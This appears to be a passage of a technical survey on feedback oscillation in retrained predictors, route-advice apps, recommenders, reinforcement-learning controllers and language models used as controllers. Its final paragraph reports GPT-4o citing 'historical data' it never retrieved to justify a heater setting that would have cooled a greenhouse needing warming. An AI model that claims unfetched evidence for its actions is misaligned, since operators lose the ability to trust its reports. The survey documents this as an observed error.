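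The clinic could damp the swings by moving the forecast only part of the way to the latest mean. With $\varepsilon = -1.2$ and half-steps, the forecasts run 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55, which is very close to the stable value. Fitting to all past rounds instead of the latest one also works, and gives 0, 10, 4, 4.4, 4.48. The drawback is a slower response if the underlying demand changes. Neither remedy helps in the last row of the table. There the latest mean is always further from the stable point than the forecast is, so smaller steps only slow the forecast's movement away from that point.

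### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues extend this to models with many parameters. Their condition for retraining to converge is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures the size of the response but not its direction. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ units, measured as the average distance that data points must travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, has minimum curvature $\gamma$, and its slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the parameters or the data. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 2, so the condition becomes $|\varepsilon| < 1$, as in the table.

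The condition is tight because retraining can fail to converge once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$. It can also fail when the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, since the minimum then always lies at one end of the permitted range. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of such a loss in which the parameter jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the response. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Both cases resemble the on-off heater in the previous section.

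They also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a logistic-regression classifier, a simple statistical model, to predict loan defaults. The simulation started from 18,357 real credit records and used a formula for the applicants' reactions. Each applicant shifted three features, such as the number of open credit lines, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, but this did not change whether the applicant defaulted. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. In a version with two features, the classifier's parameters oscillated.

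When Perdomo and colleagues replaced each full refit with a single small step, none of the response strengths they tried met the theoretical condition for that method, yet the runs with weaker responses still settled. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary in this setting. The simulation assumes how strongly applicants react, so it can't show how strongly real applicants would.

Most of this theory applies when the model's influence is small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is large. With a penalty $\delta$ on large forecasts, the clinic's equation becomes

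$$\theta_{n+1} = \frac{\mu + \varepsilon\,\theta_n}{1+\delta},$$

and retraining settles from any starting point exactly when $|\varepsilon| < 1+\delta$. A penalty of 0.5 is enough to stabilise the second row of the table. It also biases the result, because the forecasts settle at 3.70 when the stable value is 4.55.

Hardt shows how to remove this bias using three successive forecasts. In the first row of the table, which has no penalty, the forecast rises by 10 and then falls by 8. The ratio of these changes, −0.8, is $\varepsilon$, and the clinic can use it to calculate the stable forecast of 5.56 without waiting for the swings to fade. The method requires a linear response that stays the same from round to round. It is also sensitive to noise, especially near the stable point, where the changes are small and random variation could dominate their ratio.

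The same arithmetic describes language models trained partly on text from earlier models. Hardt finds that if a share $\lambda$ of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human distribution by $\lambda$. The error shrinks slowly, without alternating. When 90 per cent of the text is synthetic, the error takes 22 rounds to fall by nine-tenths. If developers also keep all the old text and a tenth of each new batch is human, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly.

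### Several learners and one outcome

A learner that is stable alone may become unstable alongside other learners. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several learners forecasting the same outcome, such as hedge funds forecasting a price. Learner $i$ pushes the outcome away from its own forecast with strength $\lambda_i$. The sum of these strengths, $L$, is the learners' collective influence. All the learners update in steps whose size depends on a learning rate $\eta$.

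Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given set of influences and under some technical conditions, the forecasts converge if the learning rates are small enough. They also prove that in models with two features, whatever learning rate the learners share, the system becomes chaotic once their collective influence is large enough.

Their simulation tracks the weight that the model puts on the first feature, which has a stable value of 0.7. Near that value, their equations give a gain of $4.2\,\eta(1+L)$, and the usual limit of 2 applies. If every learner has an influence of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05, one learner alone has a gain of 0.42, so a test of that learner alone would show its learning rate to be safe by a wide margin. Eight learners together have a gain of 1.89 and still settle, but a ninth raises the gain to 2.1, which is over the limit.

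The weight alternates just above the limit and becomes chaotic at higher gains. Piliouras and Yu show a chaotic run with $L = 14$ and $\eta = 0.05$, a gain of 3.15. From a starting weight of 0.2, their formula gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 and 0.99. An observer could easily mistake these weights for noise, although the equation contains no randomness. A learning rate below about 0.032 would make the stable value attracting again.

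Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two runs repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. Such a set can exist even if most starting points lead to regular behaviour, so the theorem alone does not describe a typical run. A single learner with an influence of 14 produces the same numbers, so several learners aren't essential.

### Drivers who follow the same advice

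Route advice is self-negating too, but roads add dynamics of their own, because cars accumulate on them. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, model drivers who can switch to a faster route at every junction. In their simplest case, traffic enters at a constant rate $Q$ and divides between two identical highways. Let $r$ be the share of drivers taking the first highway and $z$ the amount by which the second is denser. When both are congested, each releases cars at its fixed maximum rate, and

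$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Q(1-2r), \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = r(1-r)\,z .$$

Drivers drift towards the emptier highway as long as it stays emptier. The split is most lopsided when the densities become equal, so the densities overshoot and the imbalance reverses. The quantity $z^2/2 - Q\ln[r(1-r)]$ stays constant (the formula in the paper has a sign error), so the swings neither grow nor shrink. Their size depends on the starting point, so they aren't strictly a limit cycle.

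When the two highways flow freely, each releases more cars as it fills, which damps the swings until the traffic settles. The cycling therefore continues indefinitely only if the highways stay congested. If less traffic enters than the two highways can release together, the number of cars on them falls until they flow freely again and the damping returns.

Bianchin and Pasqualetti compare their model with sensor data from two parallel freeways in Southern California, SR60 and I-10, on Friday 6 March 2020. The traffic densities came from the sensors, and the traffic model's parameters came from the highways' recorded characteristics. The sensors did not measure the share of drivers choosing each freeway, so that came from the model. The measured and modelled densities look similar, but one day of densities cannot show that drivers were switching because of an app, since ordinary changes in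 demand also make traffic rise and fall.

One proposed remedy is to make the app's response depend on congestion. In one version, drivers switch routes only when travel times exceed their equilibrium values, and they switch faster when the excess is larger. This stopped the oscillation in a simulated network of seven roads. An operator would need to know the equilibrium travel times to use it.

Out-of-date information can make traffic swing back and forth between roads. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models drivers who choose between two identical roads using delayed travel times. They favour the road reported as faster, but some still take the other. Beyond a critical delay, a small imbalance in traffic sets off swings that grow until both roads jam.

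The critical delay depends heavily on how full the roads are. In one of the paper's examples, traffic enters at about 85 per cent of the rate the two roads can carry. Linearising the equations at that rate gives a critical delay of about 5.5 times the travel time on an empty road. For a road that takes ten minutes when empty, that is 55 minutes, very old for a live traffic report. Close to full capacity, the critical delay drops to about 16 minutes. The delay also includes the time between choosing a route and reaching the affected road, so even a fresh report can be out of date by the time the driver gets there.

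The first of two remedies Krall and colleagues tested was to report travel times based on average traffic over a long period. Averaging almost always increased the traffic the two roads could carry when the delay was ten times the empty-road travel time, but always reduced it when the delay equalled that time. Averaging adds delay, like the filters in the previous section, but the added delay matters less when the information is already old.

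The other remedy lowers the gain by withholding the information from some drivers, who then choose at random. In the two-road example at 85 per cent of capacity, the linearised equations are stable at any delay if fewer than about 61 per cent of drivers receive the information. Krall and colleagues tested the idea by simulating individual vehicles on a five-by-five grid of streets. At long delays, the grid carried the most traffic when only some of the drivers were informed. When the information was nearly current, informing fewer drivers always reduced capacity. Neither model uses sensor data from real roads.

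Route advice does not always cause oscillation. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, also model two roads, but limit how many cars can enter each one as it fills. They prove that traffic always converges to a single equilibrium. But the advice can still leave part of the traffic queuing at the entrance, unable to enter either road, even though a different split would let everyone through. This is more likely when many drivers use the app and follow it closely.

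The models differ in how drivers respond to travel times. Toso and colleagues let the split between the roads follow current travel times instantly. Bianchin and Pasqualetti let it change gradually, so past travel times still affect it, and Krall and colleagues add an explicit delay. In these models, the oscillation comes from that memory or delay, and the number of people using the app is not enough to predict it.

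### Why recommenders tend to lock in

Drivers avoid a road that an app has made crowded, but viewers often watch more of what a platform promotes. Most models of recommendation therefore contain positive feedback, which produces amplification rather than alternation.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) treats users, creators and the recommender as three coupled systems. Each has an internal state, such as a user's preferences, and an output, such as a click or a new video, that affects the others. The paper describes several positive feedback loops. Recommendations that match a user's opinions can make those opinions more extreme. Users whom the recommender predicts poorly receive worse suggestions and engage less. Creators who attract early attention get more exposure, which brings them more attention.

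A model with two videos of equal quality shows how such a loop can leave path dependence. Let the platform give a fraction $m$ of its recommendations equally to both videos and divide the rest in proportion to each video's clicks raised to a power $a$. The power measures how strongly the platform rewards engagement. If video A receives a share $s$ of the recommendations, and clicks are proportional to recommendations, its next share is

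$$s_{n+1} = \frac{m}{2} + (1-m)\,\frac{s_n^{\,a}}{s_n^{\,a} + (1-s_n)^a} .$$

Near an even split, each round multiplies the imbalance by $a(1-m)$. The imbalance fades if this product is below 1 and grows until one video dominates if it is above 1. With $a = 1$, any amount of equal promotion restores balance. With $a = 2$ and $m = 0.2$, the product is 1.6, so a chance lead of 51 to 49 grows to about 88 to 12 within ten rounds and settles close to that.

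With the same settings, video A also stays dominant until video B attracts about 1.52 times as many clicks per recommendation as A. If the two then become equally attractive again, B keeps the lead it has gained. This is the same path dependence as in the first section's example of positive feedback with saturation, and the shares never oscillate.

A single correction does not last in such a loop. If the platform resets the shares to 50 each but keeps the same rule, the next chance imbalance grows again. To remove the path dependence when $a = 2$, the platform would have to divide at least half of its recommendations equally. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly argue that a static fairness correction may fail because the feedback that caused the disparity continues. They recommend including fairness in what the platform optimises over time.

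Hardt reaches a more optimistic conclusion about ranking. In this model, a video's watch time is the sum of its quality, weighted by $\alpha$, and the platform's previous prediction, weighted by $\beta$. If the platform rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, the ranking converges to the ranking by quality, however large $\beta$ is, unless the predictions start as the exact opposite of quality. Convergence can be slow. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.9, the proof guarantees only that a measure of the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round.

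This is consistent with the two-video model because the two rest on different assumptions. Hardt assumes a linear response, so doubling a prediction doubles its effect, whereas the power of 2 in the two-video model rewards a leading video more than proportionally. Hardt also assumes that every kind of item continues to appear in the data. A platform that shows only its top-ranked items breaks this assumption, because it collects no clicks on the rest and cannot discover that it has underrated them.

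The guarantee also requires positive feedback. A recommender can oscillate if promotion makes items less attractive to its users, perhaps because they tire of what the platform promotes. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1.2$, for example, the next retraining exactly reverses a perfect ranking, and the one after restores it.

### Applying a model to a platform it was not fitted to

None of these models was fitted to the records of a working recommender, and none contains a language model. They can still disprove general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The grid simulation disproves the claim that giving more drivers travel times always relieves congestion, and the equilibrium that Toso and colleagues found disproves the claim that real-time advice must cause oscillation. Determining which of the two describes a particular city requires data on who received the advice, when, and which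 road they took.

The models also show which quantity to measure, which for the clinic is $\varepsilon$, the change in the average wait when the forecast rises by one minute. The clinic could estimate it by adding small random amounts to its published forecast and comparing the waits that follow. It would have to vary the forecast by day rather than by patient, because everyone on a given day joins the same queue. The estimate would also need to be precise. If it were −0.8 with a margin of error of 0.3, the clinic still wouldn't know whether retraining on each day's waits would make its forecasts settle or swing ever more widely.

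## Experiments with reinforcement-learning controllers

Researchers can record every sensor reading and action of a robot, drone or car, whereas models of retraining and route advice have to assume how people respond. Many researchers have found that policies trained by reinforcement learning chatter, meaning that their actions oscillate rapidly. The policies in these experiments are neural networks trained for one kind of task, not language models, and most learned in simulation.

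### Why trained policies chatter

A typical reward measures how well the task is going, such as how fast a simulated animal runs, and charges nothing for changing the action. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, use optimal-control theory to explain why such rewards favour extreme actions. In their model the action $a$ lies between −1 and 1, and the state's rate of change depends on it linearly. If each action carries a cost $c(a)$, the best action at any moment is the one that maximises

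$$b\,a - c(a),$$

where $b$ is the improvement in future reward per unit of action.

| Cost of an action | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if $b$ is positive, −1 if it is negative |
| Equal to its size | 1 if $b$ is above 1, −1 if it is below −1, otherwise 0 |
| Equal to its square | $b/2$, or the nearest limit if that is out of range |

Without a penalty, the expression is a straight line in $a$, so its maximum lies at one end of the range. If $b$ drifts from 0.1 to −0.1, the best action jumps from full forward to full reverse. With the squared penalty, the best action moves only from 0.05 to −0.05. Engineers call a controller that uses only the extremes "bang-bang", and the on-off heater is an example.

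Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual policy, which can choose any action in the range, with one limited to the two extremes. They tested this with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole on a cart. The restricted policies generally scored about as well as the ordinary ones, many of which had also learned to use mostly extreme actions. A high benchmark score is therefore little evidence that a controller acts smoothly.

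Chattering also occurs in tasks with almost no physics. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) gave agents a toy task in which each action directly changes the distance to a goal, without noise or delay. The ideal action equals the distance, a gain of 1. The agents learned a policy close to two-valued, making a large move in whichever direction reduces the error. Suppose every move has size 1 and the error is 0.1. The agent overshoots to −0.9, moves back to 0.1 and repeats forever. Its gain at an error of 0.1 is 10, far above the stability limit of 2.

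Such a policy takes very different actions in nearly identical states. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in action per unit of change in state. If a controller acts on a single error and does nothing when that error is zero, its gain cannot exceed this constant. Mysore and colleagues also found that networks were more prone to rough control when they could act much faster than the system responded.

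The effect of randomness in the policy is less certain. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* that algorithms which reward varied actions to encourage exploration make oscillation worse. Mysore and colleagues found that SAC and PPO, the two algorithms they tested that learn random policies, produced much smoother actions on a pendulum task than the other two. These findings may differ because Chen and colleagues studied choices from a short list of actions, while Mysore and colleagues studied continuous actions.

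Simulators that leave out the real machine's lags add to the problem. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, trained one of their car controllers on the assumption that a car reaches its commanded acceleration instantly. A real car's lag then acts as extra delay. They also found that a reward can make oscillation the best strategy. With realistic gear shifts in the fuel model, driving at a constant speed did not always use the least fuel, and optimisation tended to produce unsteady driving. They therefore trained on a smoothed fuel model in which steady driving is best.

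### Measuring smoothness by frequency

Mysore and colleagues introduced a score that later studies also use. A Fourier transform splits the recorded actions into regular swings of different frequencies, and the score weights each swing by its frequency:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i .$$

Here $M_i$ is the amplitude of the swing at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies, and $f_s$ is the number of actions per second. A lower score means smoother control. A swing that reverses at every step has frequency $f_s/2$, the highest that can be measured, and counts 25 times as much as an equally large swing with a full cycle of 50 steps.

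Mysore and colleagues summed over all frequencies because the networks' actions often had no single dominant peak. They caution that scores from different tasks may not be comparable. The score describes only the actions, so a heavy machine may move smoothly even when its motors receive a very rough signal.

### Penalising rough actions during training

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty for large or changing actions from the reward. Seyde and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot. Its actions became smaller and smoother, but it performed worse on the original task and coped only slightly better with faulty sensors. Penalties can also prevent learning when rewards are so rare that the agent must explore to find any. In such tasks, ordinary policies with an action penalty learned to do almost nothing, while bang-bang policies still succeeded because they could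 not choose small actions.

Mysore and colleagues left the reward alone and put the penalty in the objective that trains the policy. Their method, CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), maximises

$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert ,$$

where $J$ is the usual objective and $\pi(s)$ is the policy's action in state $s$. The temporal penalty, with weight $\lambda_T$, compares successive actions. The spatial penalty, with weight $\lambda_S$, compares the current action with the one the policy would take in a nearby state $\bar s_t$. The algorithm draws that state at random from a normal distribution around the current one, with a spread based on the expected measurement noise.

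CAPS made actions smoother in all 16 combinations of four algorithms and four simulated tasks. Its effect on reward depended on the task. Average reward fell for three of the four algorithms on the pendulum but rose for all four on Ant, a four-legged robot.

Mysore and colleagues then flew a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, under several controllers. Each controller had to follow a pilot's commands for how fast the drone should rotate.

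| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Score in simulation (× 1,000) | Score in flight (× 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

The often-quoted cut in power use of almost 80 per cent with CAPS is relative to Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward was meant to encourage smooth control. The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties. CAPS drew 40 per cent less current than the conventional controller, but its tracking error was nearly twice as large.

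The controllers were much rougher in flight than in simulation. Agents trained with only the temporal penalty scored about 20 times worse on smoothness in flight, and CAPS agents about 8 times worse. Even so, every CAPS agent was fit to fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight agents had been.

Filtering the output of a finished policy worked badly in the toy task. Two common filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third made the agent lose control completely. The network had learned to control a system without the filter's lag. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks if the agent could also see past states, but it failed on the drone. Deadbands and rate limits also change the system that the policy learned to control, so a policy needs to be tested again when either is added.

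### Smooth policies and smooth action sequences

Chen and colleagues point out that a policy can treat similar states similarly and still produce an erratic sequence of actions. Suppose a driving agent accelerates or brakes with equal probability in every state. Its policy is perfectly smooth because it never varies with the state, but the agent changes its action at half of all steps on average. They measure this switching with the oscillation ratio, the share of steps at which the action differs from the previous one.

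Their method, policy inertia, gives the agent some probability of repeating its last action:

$$\pi(\cdot\mid s_t,a_{t-1}) = \mu\,\delta(a_{t-1}) + (1-\mu)\,\pi^{\text{core}}(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

The first term puts all its probability on the last action, and $\pi^{\text{core}}$ is an ordinary policy. In the driving example, $\mu = 0.8$ would lower the oscillation ratio from 0.5 to 0.1. A second network learns to set $\mu$ from the current state and the last action, so $\mu$ can be high when a change would be pointless and low when the agent needs to react.

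Chen and colleagues prove that for any core policy, some choice of $\mu$ gives an equal or lower oscillation ratio and an equal or higher reward. This guarantee is weak because $\mu = 0$, which leaves the core policy unchanged, always satisfies it. Better evidence comes from experiments on four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, where the method switched actions much less often than a standard SAC agent and earned similar rewards.

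In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.05 from the reward whenever the agent changed its action. This penalty reduced oscillation in an overtaking task but backfired at an intersection. They suspect that rewards at the intersection were so rare that the penalty led the agents to a poor strategy. Forcing $\mu$ to stay high reduced oscillation but also reduced performance.

### Comparing states with a common predecessor

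CAPS draws nearby states at random, so it may pick states the system never reaches. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, instead treat two states as similar if both could follow the same previous state. When noise means that one state can lead to several next states, the policy should take similar actions in all of them.

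Their method, ASAP, adds a second output to the policy network that predicts the next action from the previous state. This prediction, $\hat\pi(s_{t-1})$, approximates the average action over the possible next states. The spatial penalty is the squared distance between the actual action and the prediction:

$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \hat\pi(s_{t-1})\rVert^2 .$$

A matching term trains the predictor. ASAP also takes a temporal penalty from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS. If $d_t = a_{t+1}-a_t$ is the change in action after step $t$, the penalty is

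$$L_T = \left\lVert \frac{d_t-d_{t-1}}{\tanh(d_t+d_{t-1})+\epsilon}\right\rVert^2 .$$

The numerator is the second difference, which measures how much the change in action varies from one step to the next. The action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at every step, so the temporal penalty in CAPS is the same for both. The second difference is 0 for the first sequence and has magnitude 2 for the second. The denominator increases this contrast because it is close to zero when the action returns to its value from two steps earlier. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

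On six tasks from the Gymnasium benchmark, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43.3 per cent with PPO and 27.9 per cent with SAC. The score fell most, by 89.5 per cent, for a one-legged hopping robot trained with PPO, but the robot's average reward also fell, from 2,902 to 2,691. For a two-legged walker, the score fell by 80.4 per cent and the reward rose from 2,654 to 3,128. Rewards varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 1,000 on both tasks.

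Most of the improvement on these two robots came from the older temporal penalty. For the hopper, that penalty alone lowered the score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding ASAP's spatial penalty lowered it further to 0.179. For the walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.541 with the temporal penalty alone and to 0.345 with both.

Kwak and Hwang also tested ASAP in Isaac-Lab, a more detailed robot simulator, with observation noise and randomly varied physics. With ASAP, a robot arm reaching for a target ended up 0.62 cm away on average instead of 0.90 cm, and its score fell by 31.3 per cent. When an arm lifted a cube, the score fell by 60 per cent and the average reward hardly changed, but the spread of the rewards doubled, apparently because some agents failed to learn the task properly. All of these results come from simulation.

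### Smoothness and success in a humanoid robot

Smoothness penalties may prevent a robot from making movements that require abrupt changes of force. *Athena-WBC* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) studied this in a simulation of an 80 kg humanoid built by XPENG. The robot had to copy recorded human movements, and a run failed if the robot's height, heading or body position strayed too far at any moment.

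The baseline controller's reward penalized effort and abrupt actions. It was compared with a version without these penalties and with two others that replaced them with CAPS or Grad-CAPS in the training objective.

| Smoothness method | Success, general motions | Success, hard motions | Action rate | High-frequency share of action energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties (baseline) | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.9% |
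| None | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 6.3% |
| CAPS | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 1.1% |
| Grad-CAPS | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.7% |

The action rate is the average squared change between successive actions, and the last column gives the share of action energy between 8 and 25 Hz. Without penalties, the failure rate on the hard motions fell from 8.2 to 4.7 per cent, but the controller became too rough to use on a real robot. Its high-frequency share was above the baseline's on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips.

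Grad-CAPS kept about 60 per cent of the gain in success on general motions and 45 per cent on hard ones, while moving almost as smoothly as the baseline. Its high-frequency share was below the baseline's on 3,441 clips, compared with 584 for CAPS. The balance between success and smoothness depends on the penalty weights that Jiang and colleagues chose.

The final controller combined several trained policies and was then trained further with reinforcement learning. It succeeded on 94.89 per cent of the hard motions, but its action rate was 1.03, almost twice the baseline's. Systematic tests on the physical robot are still to come.

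### Slow swings and delay

The humanoid still swayed slowly during some movements after training with CAPS or Grad-CAPS, and heavier penalties did not remove the sway. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a slow swing changes the action so little from one step to the next that it barely increases the penalties.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. For a swing with a period of $N$ steps, the change between steps is proportional to $\sin(\pi/N)$. The table shows how much weight each measure gives a swing, relative to one of the same amplitude that reverses at every step. The periods are those at which the simple loop in the first section reaches its stability limit.

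| Delay (steps) | Steps per swing | Smoothness score | Squared change in action | Squared second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 6 | 33% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 42 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.003% |

A longer delay makes the oscillation slower, which lowers its score on all three measures. Second differences are the best of the three at isolating chattering but the worst at detecting a slow limit cycle. A developer who relied on them alone could make a controller look very smooth while a robot or a room's temperature still swung widely.

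A smooth policy can also start to oscillate when the machine has a delay that the simulator lacked. With one step of delay, even the ideal policy in the toy task of Mysore and colleagues would produce the endless six-step oscillation described in the first section. Smoothness penalties help with this problem only if they also lower the policy's gain.

Seyde and colleagues simulated delayed, noisy and missing sensor readings, as well as less frequent control. Bang-bang policies and ordinary ones kept similar shares of their original reward. Seyde and colleagues suggest that the robots' bodies smoothed the abrupt inputs. However, the test measured reward, so a policy could have oscillated and still scored well. The reward also left out wear, heat and energy use, the main reasons to avoid chattering on real hardware.

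Training under more varied conditions can narrow the gap between simulation and reality. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on a scaled-down roundabout, where a policy with noise added to its readings and actions cut travel time by 5 per cent compared with one without it. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) sets up a car-following task with varying vehicle mass, tyre grip and engine inertia. Engine inertia slows the response to the throttle, so the task includes a lag that simulators with instant acceleration leave out.

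### Cars that damp stop-and-go waves

Learned controllers can also remove an oscillation that people cause. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels back along the road. Suppose each driver's drop in speed is 5 per cent larger than that of the car ahead. After 24 drivers, the drop is 3.2 times as large. If every 25th car is automated, the waves shrink only if that car's drop in speed is less than about 31 per cent of the drop of the car ahead. The automated car can achieve this by leaving a larger gap and slowing down gradually as the gap closes.

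*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment with 22 cars on a circular track. A wave formed and, after about 90 seconds, settled into a steady pattern in which every car repeatedly sped up and braked. One automated car was enough to remove the wave. Jang and colleagues report that such a car reduced the variance in speed by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent. That car followed a formula written by engineers, but a team at Berkeley later trained a reinforcement-learning agent to reproduce the result in simulation.

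The largest test of this idea on a public road, as of 2023, took place in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes the fleet of 100 cars and its two-layer control system. A central planner sent target speeds to the cars, and a controller in each car combined the target with readings from the car's own sensors. The planner's commercial traffic data were about three minutes old, long enough for a car moving at 10 metres per second to cover 1.8 km. The planner therefore had to estimate current conditions, and it also used reports that the fleet sent every second.

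Jang and colleagues trained the learned controllers with PPO in a one-lane simulator. The lead car replayed a recorded drive on the interstate, and simulated human drivers followed in a way that made waves grow. For a controller that set the car's acceleration $a_t$ directly, the reward was

$$r_t = -c_1 \bar E_t - c_2 a_t^2 - c_3\,\mathbf{1}[\text{gap outside limits}] - c_4\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}.$$

Here $\bar E_t$ is the average fuel use of the automated car and the cars behind it, $h_t$ is the gap ahead and $v_t$ is the car's speed. The last term applies only above a minimum gap and speed. The squared term penalizes harsh acceleration, as in the last row of this section's first table. The penalties on large gaps are necessary because a car that stopped would use the least fuel. Guardrails made the car brake when it came too close to the one ahead and accelerate when it fell too far behind.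 The third term discouraged the policy from relying on these guardrails.

In one simulation, 10 of 200 cars used this controller. The lead car stopped, but the automated cars kept moving, and speed varied less with each automated car along the line. Average fuel efficiency across all 200 cars improved by 12.67 per cent compared with simulated human driving.

The learned controller that ran on the road instead chose the speed and gap settings of the car's existing cruise control. In simulations where 4 per cent of cars were automated, it improved fuel economy by 21 or 30 per cent in traffic with a strong wave, depending on the version of the planner, while average speed fell by about 2 per cent. Fuel economy improved by only 3 per cent at a bottleneck and did not improve in free-flowing traffic, where there were no waves to remove. The congested tests used only two recorded drives for the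 lead car.

Delay makes such a controller harder to train as well as to run. An automated car's action can take hundreds of steps to affect the traffic that the reward measures, so it is hard for the algorithm to identify which actions helped. As an alternative, Jang and colleagues describe a network that avoids old traffic data by using only readings from its own car and the car in front. It learned to imitate a controller that had information about traffic further ahead. Over ten simulated scenarios, the network saved 14.5 per cent of energy, compared with 16.57 per cent for the original controller.

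A one-lane simulator also omits lane changes, which matter because a larger gap gives other drivers room to cut in. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a model of lane changes fitted to data. Road tests would be needed to show whether real drivers change lanes more often around automated cars.

Roadside sensors tracked every vehicle on a four-mile stretch during the Nashville test. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used these measurements to study the traffic around one automated car in one of the four lanes. Speeds varied less, both over time and between vehicles. This result supports the idea that a single car can damp waves in real traffic, but it does not test the learned policies, because the car followed explicit rules. The effect of any controller on an open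 road is also hard to measure, because nobody can repeat the same rush hour without the automated cars.

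## Experiments with language models as process controllers

A language model can control a heater without being trained for that task, unlike the policies that ran the robots and cars in the previous section. In 2023, Song and colleagues had GPT-4 control the heating and cooling of buildings. According to *From Detection to Action* (2026), the prompt at each step gave the objective, examples of readings with suitable actions, and the current sensor values. The model performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

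### A greenhouse run by GPT-4o

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o control of a miniature greenhouse, a box 60 cm tall with a live plant inside. The model could set a 100-watt heater from off to full power in steps of 5 per cent and turn a fan on or off. Its task was to make the temperature in the box follow a changing target.

In the simplest version, the language model worked from the prompt alone. In another it could look up earlier experiments in a database, and in the rest it could test settings on a predictive model of the greenhouse before choosing one. All versions followed the target temperature. The prompt-only version used a few heater levels and kept the temperature fairly smooth, while the database version mostly ran the heater near zero or full power. The versions with a predictor used more levels, but some still oscillated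 near the target.

The logged decisions show that changing the predictor changed the agent's gain, meaning how much power it applied for the same temperature error. In one case the greenhouse was at 27 °C and the target was 30 °C. A neural-network predictor forecast 30.08 °C at full power and 28.93 °C at 80 per cent. GPT-4o chose 80 per cent because full power might overshoot. The log also lists 80 per cent as the setting that came closest to 30 °C, although the forecast for full power was closer. With a different predictor and the same temperatures, the forecast for full power was only 28.97 °C, and GPT-4o chose full power.

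GPT-4o made a more serious error when the target was 31 °C, the greenhouse was at 28.4 °C and the surrounding air was at 22.6 °C. It stopped before retrieving any temperatures from the database, but still cited "historical data" and set the heater to 75 per cent with the fan on. If the fan delivers its rated flow, the paper's basic heat equation gives a final temperature of about 26 °C, so this setting would have cooled a greenhouse that needed warming. The loop has positive feedback while such a setting lasts.

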